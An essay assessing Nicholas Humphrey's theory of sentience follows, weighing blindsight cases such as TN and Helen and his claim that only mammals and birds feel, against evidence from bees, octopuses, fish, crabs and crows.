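The hit rate is how often the person says "yes" when there is a light, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say it when there is none. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and d′ is the difference between the two results. Suppose a cautious patient says "yes" to 16% of flashes and 2% of blanks. Then z is about −1 for the hits and −2 for the false alarms, so d′ is about 1. In the standard model, someone with a d′ of 1 who has to choose which of two intervals contained a flash will be right about 76% of the time. The same patient denies seeing 84% of flashes, so caution alone can produce what looks like blindsight.

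The calculation shows that patients might deny having a faint visual experience, but not that they have one, since a light detector with a high threshold would produce the same numbers.

Some evidence suggests that people with blindsight have faint visual experience. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, then let her rate how clearly she saw instead of choosing between seeing and not seeing. According to *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, she did no better than chance when she chose "nothing seen", and did better only when she reported at least a weak experience. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, describes patients who perform better when researchers ask them to report being "aware" of a signal than when researchers ask about "seeing" it.

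*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (December 2025) tested eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All of them reported at least occasional vision or some non-visual sensation in the blind field. Four reported this on more than a tenth of trials, and one of the four was "confident about color but not shape". Some of the rarer reports from the other four may only reflect eye movements that brought the stimulus into view.

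*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* describes patients who accurately locate flashes of light but class them as blanks when given that option. Caution could explain this, but the results from a patient called GY are harder to explain that way. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* reports that Azzopardi and Cowey found his sensitivity (d′) differed between saying whether a stimulus was there and making a forced choice. If he were merely cautious, d′ should have been the same in both tasks. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, granted that Phillips could explain some of the studies but criticised his view as a general account.

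A patient called SL is hard to classify as having either blindsight or degraded vision. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) found that she seemed to have one or the other depending on how they asked about her experience. In another study, *Lights from the Dark*, she could judge the orientation of moving stripes without experiencing it, though she did have a visual sensation that something had appeared. That sensation was the same whether the stripes were moving or still, but her success in judging their orientation depended on motion. She was apparently using information that her sensation did not contain.

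*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, published in March 2026, favours the degraded-vision interpretation but allows that true blindsight is possible. The evidence so far suggests that patients differ. One clear case of vision without sensation would show that it can happen, but Humphrey cannot assume that everyone diagnosed with blindsight sees without sensation.

### TN and Helen

Humphrey thinks he has met a particularly clear case in TN, a man who lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain at 52, in two strokes 36 days apart. According to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, TN used a stick and needed a guide, and extensive tests found no evidence that he was aware of seeing anything. But when researchers inspired by the work with Helen had him walk down a cluttered hallway, he avoided every obstacle. Scientific American's *Uncanny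 Sight in the Blind* reports that he afterwards insisted he had simply walked along it.

However, De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna (2024) later found, in *On the bright side of blindsight*, that TN could detect coloured objects, especially red ones. He did so slowly and with effort, but he reported full awareness of the colour. The researchers thought this fitted neither of the standard types of blindsight, in which patients report either no awareness or only a vague sense that something happened. According to the BPS Research Digest, they want to re-examine other patients because formal tests may miss abilities like TN's.

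Humphrey reports that TN also recognised facial expressions and commented unprompted on what he perceived, but said he had no visual sensations anywhere. Humphrey takes this to be cognitive consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. He suggests that other patients seem less aware because most have damage on only one side, so normal vision on the other side may dominate and keep them from noticing what they can still perceive.

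The same facts could also fit degraded vision, since TN may have faint, strange experiences of colour that he does not think deserve to be called sensations. Asking him to rate how clearly he sees each object, as Overgaard and colleagues did with GR, would help to decide between the two readings, though he might use the scale to rate his confidence instead.

If Humphrey is right about TN, the case may undercut his argument that sensation makes perception feel like one's own. He supported that argument by citing patients such as DB, who disowned their correct guesses. TN apparently has no visual sensation but readily talks about what he perceives. Unless TN too feels that his perceptions are not his own, sensation is not necessary for that feeling of ownership, and Humphrey loses some of his evidence about the function of phenomenal consciousness.

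Humphrey now thinks that Helen, too, may have been cognitively conscious of what she saw. She hesitated at obstacles, and his old films show her preparing to reach for a peanut that was too far away, then holding back. But she could not say whether she had visual sensations, and if she consciously saw the peanut, it is less clear why anyone should think she had none.

Humphrey inferred that the monkey Helen's vision was unconscious partly because she lost confidence when frightened and confused lights with sounds. He reports that when he put a flashing light and a clicking loudspeaker close together, she sometimes reached between them. An animal with poor but conscious vision might also lose confidence under stress, and a monkey that has learned to reach for one thing on a stick might reach for another. Testing sighted monkeys in the same way would show how much of the confusion came from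 her injury.

Humphrey's other reason is that people with similar brain damage say they have no visual sensation. In 2025, he wrote that he assumes the same was true of Helen. That is a sensible inference if the patients are describing their experience correctly, but if they have faint sensations they do not report, she may have had them too.

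## The objection that sentience reaches beyond mammals and birds

British law has recognised lobsters and octopuses as sentient since 2022. Humphrey thinks that neither feels anything, and he says the same of fish, frogs, lizards and insects. His argument runs:

1. An animal can be sentient only if its brain can house feedback loops that sustain themselves, and fast nerves make this more likely.
2. Natural selection will build and keep such loops only in animals that gain from a richer sense of self.
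3. Warm blood, which he dates to around 200 million years ago, supplied both the fast nerves and a way of life in which such a self was useful.
4. Mammals and birds behave today as if they have such a self, and other animals do not.

Conclusion: only mammals and birds are sentient.

Humphrey calls this a hunch and admits that he is taking a risk in proposing it. The first two premises come from his general theory, so someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept them. But even someone who accepts the theory could doubt the third and fourth.

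### Warm blood

Humphrey argues that warm blood changed how animals lived. A cold-blooded animal's muscles and nerves slow down when the sun goes behind a cloud, while a warm-blooded animal can feed, travel and socialise by day or night and in any season. He thinks this bodily independence made animals psychologically independent too. The argument suits lizards better than fish, since deep-sea temperatures hardly change from hour to hour. Sharks and sea turtles also cross oceans without being warm-blooded in the way that mammals are.

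He also argues that warmth changed brains. He says nerve conduction speeds up by about 5% per degree Celsius, and that it nearly tripled in speed as body temperature rose from an average of about 15°C to 37°C in mammals. That is right if the increases compound (1.05²² ≈ 2.9), but if each degree adds 5% of the original speed, the speed only about doubles (1 + 22 × 0.05 = 2.1). For birds, at 40°C, speed would be about 3.4 times the original with compounding and 2.25 times without it.

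Brain size can matter more than warm blood to how long a signal takes to go round a loop. That time is the loop's length divided by the signal's speed, plus the delays at the junctions between cells. A bee's brain has a volume of about 1 cubic millimetre and a human brain about 1,300 cubic centimetres. If the two had the same shape, distances in the bee's brain would be about 109 times shorter. Insect nerve fibres are slower than the fast fibres in a human brain, but probably not by enough to cancel this out. A 10-centimetre loop at 5 metres per second takes 20 milliseconds, while a 1-millimetre loop at a tenth of that speed takes 2. An elephant's brain is thousands of times larger than a lizard's, so its loops could easily be slower despite its warm blood, yet Humphrey does not doubt that elephants are sentient.

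Some cold-blooded animals also have warm bodies or brains. Desert iguanas are active at body temperatures of around 40°C, and swordfish heat their eyes and brains well above the temperature of the water. Humphrey could reply that a loop needs steady warmth, and that an iguana cools at night. That would explain why iguanas did not evolve to rely on such loops, but it makes nerve speed less important than he suggests.

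It is also unclear whether a faster loop is more likely to keep going. A microphone howls when each trip round the circuit makes the sound louder, and moving it closer to the loudspeaker causes howling mainly because the sound arrives stronger rather than sooner. Speed could help in a brain if activity fades between trips, but warmth speeds up most processes in nerve cells, including the fading, so the gain might be small. In the delay equation described earlier, longer delays produced the more complicated attractors.

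Finally, mammals and birds probably became warm-blooded separately, because their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago and was almost certainly cold-blooded. Humphrey's account then implies that sentience evolved at least twice. That fits poorly with his bet that it exists nowhere else in the universe, and it makes a third origin, for instance in octopuses, harder to dismiss.

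### Five signs of a self

For evidence from living animals, Humphrey relies on five questions that he asked in *Sentience*. Do the animals:

- have a robust sense of self, centred on sensory experience?
- engage in self-pleasuring activities, seeking sensations for their own sake?
- have notions of "I" and "you"?
- carry their sense of their own identity forward in time?
- use their own minds to understand what others are feeling?

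Humphrey accepts that no single answer can settle the matter, but thinks that together the answers support where he draws the line. He says that chimpanzees, dogs and parrots show a self in these ways, and that lobsters, lizards and frogs do not.

Four of the five questions are about selfhood or other minds. They are reasonable tests if sentience evolved to give animals a self that matters to them. But someone who thinks pain evolved to make animals protect their wounds would not expect every animal in pain to understand its neighbours. The second question depends less on Humphrey's view of what sentience is for, but it has other problems. Young animals may play because practice is useful, whether or not they enjoy it. An animal with feelings might never play because its young are in constant danger or because its body allows little movement.

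The octopus is the hardest case for Humphrey because it is clever and many people expect it to be sentient. He accepts that octopuses are intelligent but says that they do not take pleasure in seeking sensations, have no strong sense of themselves as individuals, and neither attribute selfhood to others nor care about it. He imagines genetic engineers giving an octopus phenomenal consciousness. He is fairly sure that this would make little or no difference to its survival, so selection would not maintain the new genes and they would soon disappear.

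This thought experiment assumes his account of what sentience is for. If the unpleasantness of pain helps an animal look after an injury, it would help an octopus with a damaged arm as much as a dog with a damaged leg. The claim about pleasure is also open to dispute. In 1999, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported that two of the eight octopuses they tested repeatedly blew jets of water at a floating object, in what looked like play. Only two did so, and they may only have been exploring, but this is the kind of behaviour that Humphrey says octopuses lack.

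### Frogs and newborn babies

In a separate argument, Humphrey compares a bullfrog catching ants to Helen, his blindsighted monkey, reaching for peanuts. Both rely on the older visual pathway through the midbrain. He assumes that seeing felt like nothing to Helen, and infers that it feels like nothing to the frog. He then extends the conclusion to the frog's taste, hearing and pain, and to most animals on Earth.

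Even if Humphrey is right about Helen, which is uncertain, her midbrain may not work like a frog's. Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka (2026), in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, point out that visual abilities probably migrated from older structures to the cortex as mammals evolved. If so, removing Helen's visual cortex may have taken away abilities that a frog still has in its midbrain. The inference from sight to pain is weaker still, because Helen's surgery affected only her vision.

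Humphrey suggests, by the same reasoning, that newborn babies have blindsight. The primary visual cortex continues to develop for at least six months after birth, when its nerve fibres gain much of their insulation. He infers that babies at first rely on the midbrain. However, the research he cites found that the primary visual cortex is already more developed at birth than other visual areas, and an immature cortex can still be active. He leaves open whether newborns feel pain, but suggests that philosophers may be wrong to be confident that they do, and wrong to be confident that lobsters are conscious.

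### Insects, fish and crustaceans

The most detailed evidence against where Humphrey draws the line on sentience concerns bees. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned that a blue target on the left of a wall held sugar water and a green one on the right did not. The experimenters then showed them a turquoise target in the middle. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to it sooner than bees that had not, as if they were more optimistic. The effect depended on dopamine, a chemical also involved in reward in mammals.

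Researchers use the same kind of test to assess the welfare of rats. Some critics suggest that the sugar only made the bees more motivated. Chittka and colleagues answer that motivation is itself a mental state, and cite later work that supports an emotion-like bias as the explanation, rather than a change in motivation or attention. But a mental state need not be felt, so Humphrey could accept that the bees expected more sugar and still deny that they felt hopeful.

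Another experiment bears directly on his question about pleasure. Bumblebees with access to small balls near their nest rolled them for long periods, though they got no food for it. They soon gave up on flowers without nectar, but they kept returning to the balls and rolled them more as time went on. Young bees rolled them more than old ones did, just as young vertebrates usually play more than old ones. Some fruit flies also seem to enjoy riding a small carousel.

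If play is evidence of feeling in parrots, it is also some evidence of feeling in bees. Humphrey could reply that bees evolved to find certain movements rewarding because practice makes them better foragers, with no feeling involved. But the same kind of explanation could apply to a parrot that slides down a roof, so he would need an independent reason to treat the two differently.

There is weaker evidence that insects have a sense of self. Bumblebees vary in size, and they take account of their own size when they fly through a gap. Large bees avoid gaps that smaller ones accept, and a bee facing a narrow gap turns her body to avoid a collision. But this may not require a sense of self, since a drone aircraft can be programmed to take account of its own width. In another study, honeybees could leave a visual test instead of choosing an answer. They left more often when the test was hard,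 and did better as a result, as if they knew when they were unsure. But they may only have learned which patterns tended to bring a bitter punishment.

Chittka and colleagues draw cautious inferences. They mention that cockroaches, even decapitated ones, can stop trying to escape from repeated shocks in a way that resembles despair. They conclude that the combined evidence makes some form of experience in insects increasingly probable, though no single line of evidence proves it.

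The evidence from fish concerns self-recognition. In the mirror test, researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it tries to remove the mark. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, passes. Masanori Kohda, Shumpei Sogawa and Redouan Bshary take this as support for the idea that self-recognition evolved early in vertebrate history, according to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025), the introduction to the collection in which Humphrey's article appeared.

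The mirror test is a poor guide to who is sentient. Dogs usually fail it, and in one study only 2 of 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old passed. Passing is more informative than failing, but a fish could match its movements to those in the mirror without feeling anything.

Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch argue that good and bad feelings act as a common currency in decision-making, allowing an animal to compare, say, hunger with danger. Their example is the hermit crab, which has to decide whether to stay in its shell, move to another, or fight for an occupied one. In experiments by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, crabs that received small electric shocks inside their shells were less likely to leave if they preferred that kind of shell. A reflex to escape shocks would not depend on the quality of the shell. Brown and Birch contrast this with a nematode worm, whose trade-offs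 they consider too inflexible to require consciousness. A thermostat with two settings can also make trade-offs, so their case depends on how flexible the crabs are.

Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg argue that an animal is at least minimally conscious if it is capable of nearly unlimited associative learning, which combines several senses, memory, and a sense of what is good or bad for the animal. They think that all vertebrates, some arthropods and the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) qualify, and that the ability first appeared in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. This would make consciousness more than twice as old as Humphrey thinks. Chittka and colleagues also attribute sentience to more animals than Humphrey does, but they doubt that basic learning is enough.

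Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller agree with Humphrey that social life favoured sentience, but they trace this to the problem of coordinating a group, which animals already faced in the Cambrian and which shoaling fish face too. Humphrey's social argument therefore supports limiting sentience to mammals and birds only if the social life that favoured it was like that of gorillas, who benefit from imagining each other's feelings. By that standard, many solitary mammals would have little use for sentience.

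Elsewhere in the collection, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux takes a narrower view than Humphrey. He declines to speculate about any animals except mammals, and suggests that even non-human mammals may have only pre-conscious states.

### Birds

Humphrey has firmer support for including birds. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) describes experiments in which crows reported whether they had seen a faint stimulus. The crows sometimes saw and sometimes missed the same stimulus when it was barely visible. Neurons in a brain region that functions similarly to the mammalian prefrontal cortex fired according to what the crow reported, regardless of what had been on the screen.

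In another study, roosters watched the shadow of a bird of prey pass overhead. They called a warning when they could see another rooster through a pane of glass, and stayed silent when alone. They also stayed silent when a mirror replaced the glass, even with another rooster hidden behind it. They apparently knew that the bird in the mirror was not a companion, although chickens fail the standard mirror test.

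These results fit Humphrey's view that birds are sentient, but they don't establish it. A crow's report shows that it has access to what it saw. Humphrey calls this cognitive consciousness, and he grants that bees have it too. The brain region involved also lacks the layered structure of a mammal's cortex. If birds can be conscious without that structure, its absence in an octopus or a fish is not a strong reason to exclude them.

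Maldarelli and Güntürkün also think that consciousness comes in degrees and may be present across much of the animal kingdom. Humphrey finds degrees of consciousness hard to imagine. In the prologue to *Sentience*, he asks what a "smidgeon" of feeling would be like and who would be having it, and says that he moves abruptly in and out of consciousness when he wakes or falls asleep. But people also get drowsy, and a person's waking abruptly is little evidence that consciousness evolved abruptly between one species and its descendants.

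### Bees and blindsight

Humphrey uses blindsight as a model of how insentient animals see. Tamietto and colleagues do not mention him, but they give a reason to doubt the model. Vision in blindsight tends to be inflexible, and does not easily combine with other senses or carry over to new situations. Bees seem to do things that blindsighted primates often cannot. They can recognise by sight an object they have only touched, learn abstract relations between shapes, and group the parts of a pattern differently according to context.

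The article is a short research proposal and reports no new experiment. Nobody has yet carried out the two direct comparisons it describes. Bees can tell groups of items apart by number even when the colours, shapes and arrangement change, and the article predicts that blindsighted primates would do no better than chance at this. Blindsighted patients cannot distinguish certain rectangles that differ only in their proportions, and the article predicts that bees could. If bees failed the rectangle test and blindsighted primates passed the number test, Humphrey's comparison would look stronger than it does now.

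Humphrey could also reply that blindsight may allow more than people have assumed, so bees' abilities may not go far beyond it. He cites research on monkeys by Takashi Isa and colleagues, who found that working memory and associative learning are possible in blindsight. Even if bees can do much more, flexible vision might require only cognitive consciousness. Tamietto and colleagues suggest testing whether bees will stake more on choices they are sure of, but Humphrey could attribute a positive result to cognitive consciousness too.

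In *Minimal self-sentience*, Baggio and Gallagher (2026) make the more basic objection that Humphrey places the threshold of sentience at a relatively advanced stage of neural organisation. They understand sentience as an automatic bodily responsiveness that is already good or bad for the animal and comes before any higher thought. That sounds much like Humphrey's sentition, an ancient bodily reaction to stimulation, except that they think the animal experiences it. They also say that substantial evidence conflicts with his view that proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, has no feel. If they are right, at least some felt experience does not depend on the sensations he set out to explain. This would not show that worms feel, but it would mean that an animal without the feedback loops he describes might still feel.

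### The cost of being wrong

A mistake about any of these animals could affect a great many of them. Before Parliament extended its animal welfare legislation to octopuses and lobsters, the British government commissioned a review from Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics. Their 2021 report assessed cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, against eight criteria. These included whether an animal has pain receptors connected to the parts of its brain that integrate information, whether painkillers change its behaviour, and whether it weighs injury against other needs. The evidence of sentience was very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs, and weaker for several groups that scientists had studied less.

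Humphrey's five questions hardly overlap with these eight. The review assessed whether animals suffer, whereas he asks whether they have a self. He would say that an animal without phenomenal sensations cannot suffer, but this is not certain. In 1999, Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man who, after a stroke, could not feel heat or pain as such in one hand. When they applied a normally painful laser to it, he reported something clearly unpleasant that he could not describe and could only vaguely locate. He did feel something, so the case does not refute Humphrey, but it suggests that a sensation can still be unpleasant after losing most of what makes it vivid.

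Scientific opinion has moved away from Humphrey's view that only mammals and birds are sentient. Klein and Barron (2025) recount in *Phenomenal interface theory* that the Cambridge Declaration of 2012 recognised consciousness in mammals and birds and considered it possible in octopuses and many other creatures. The more recent New York Declaration accepted a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Because a realistic possibility is much weaker than a finding, Humphrey could accept it and still think that sentience is most likely limited to mammals and birds.

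In his prologue, Humphrey quotes the poet Mary Oliver, who refuses to rule out that stones feel because being wrong would be too terrible. He replies, "Terrible to be wrong. Yes. But irresponsible not to be right". He observes that Norway permitted the killing of more than 1,000 whales while Switzerland made it illegal to boil lobsters alive. If whales are sentient and lobsters are not, concern for lobsters may be taking up attention that whales need.

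Protecting lobsters would waste money and effort if they feel nothing, but wrongly denying that they feel would be worse, because it could leave them in agony. People catch and farm fish and shrimp in enormous numbers, so someone who thought Humphrey 90% likely to be right could still reasonably pay for a cheap method of stunning shrimp before slaughter. How much to pay is a harder question. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) note that almost everyone agrees we should not take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, and that the practical consequences depend on what counts as excessive. Humphrey's theory can reasonably lower someone's estimate of the risk, but the evidence for it is too weak to bring the estimate close to zero.

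### Three classes of animals

In his 2025 revision, Humphrey put bees, octopuses and frogs in a middle group, between unconscious animals such as worms and sentient ones such as dogs. He described this group as cognitively conscious but not sentient.

He adopts global workspace theory for the middle class. In this theory, the brain displays some of its representations so that a central process can combine them and make decisions. He thinks such a workspace evolved very early, because it makes animals cleverer and is fairly simple to build.

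Under the revision, bees and octopuses no longer count as creatures with nothing going on in their minds, which is a substantial concession. Much of the evidence from Chittka and colleagues, such as bees leaving a test when they are unsure, fits easily with placing bees in the middle category.

But the revision does not move the boundary of sentience. Humphrey still thinks that a frog probably feels no pain, and on his revised view, as on his earlier one, an octopus cannot suffer. Intelligence, flexible learning and even knowledge of one's own uncertainty now count as evidence only of cognitive consciousness. Critics who argue for wider sentience therefore have to point to behaviour of the kind in his five questions, above all seeking out sensations for their own sake. The ball-rolling bees are already a problem for him on that point.
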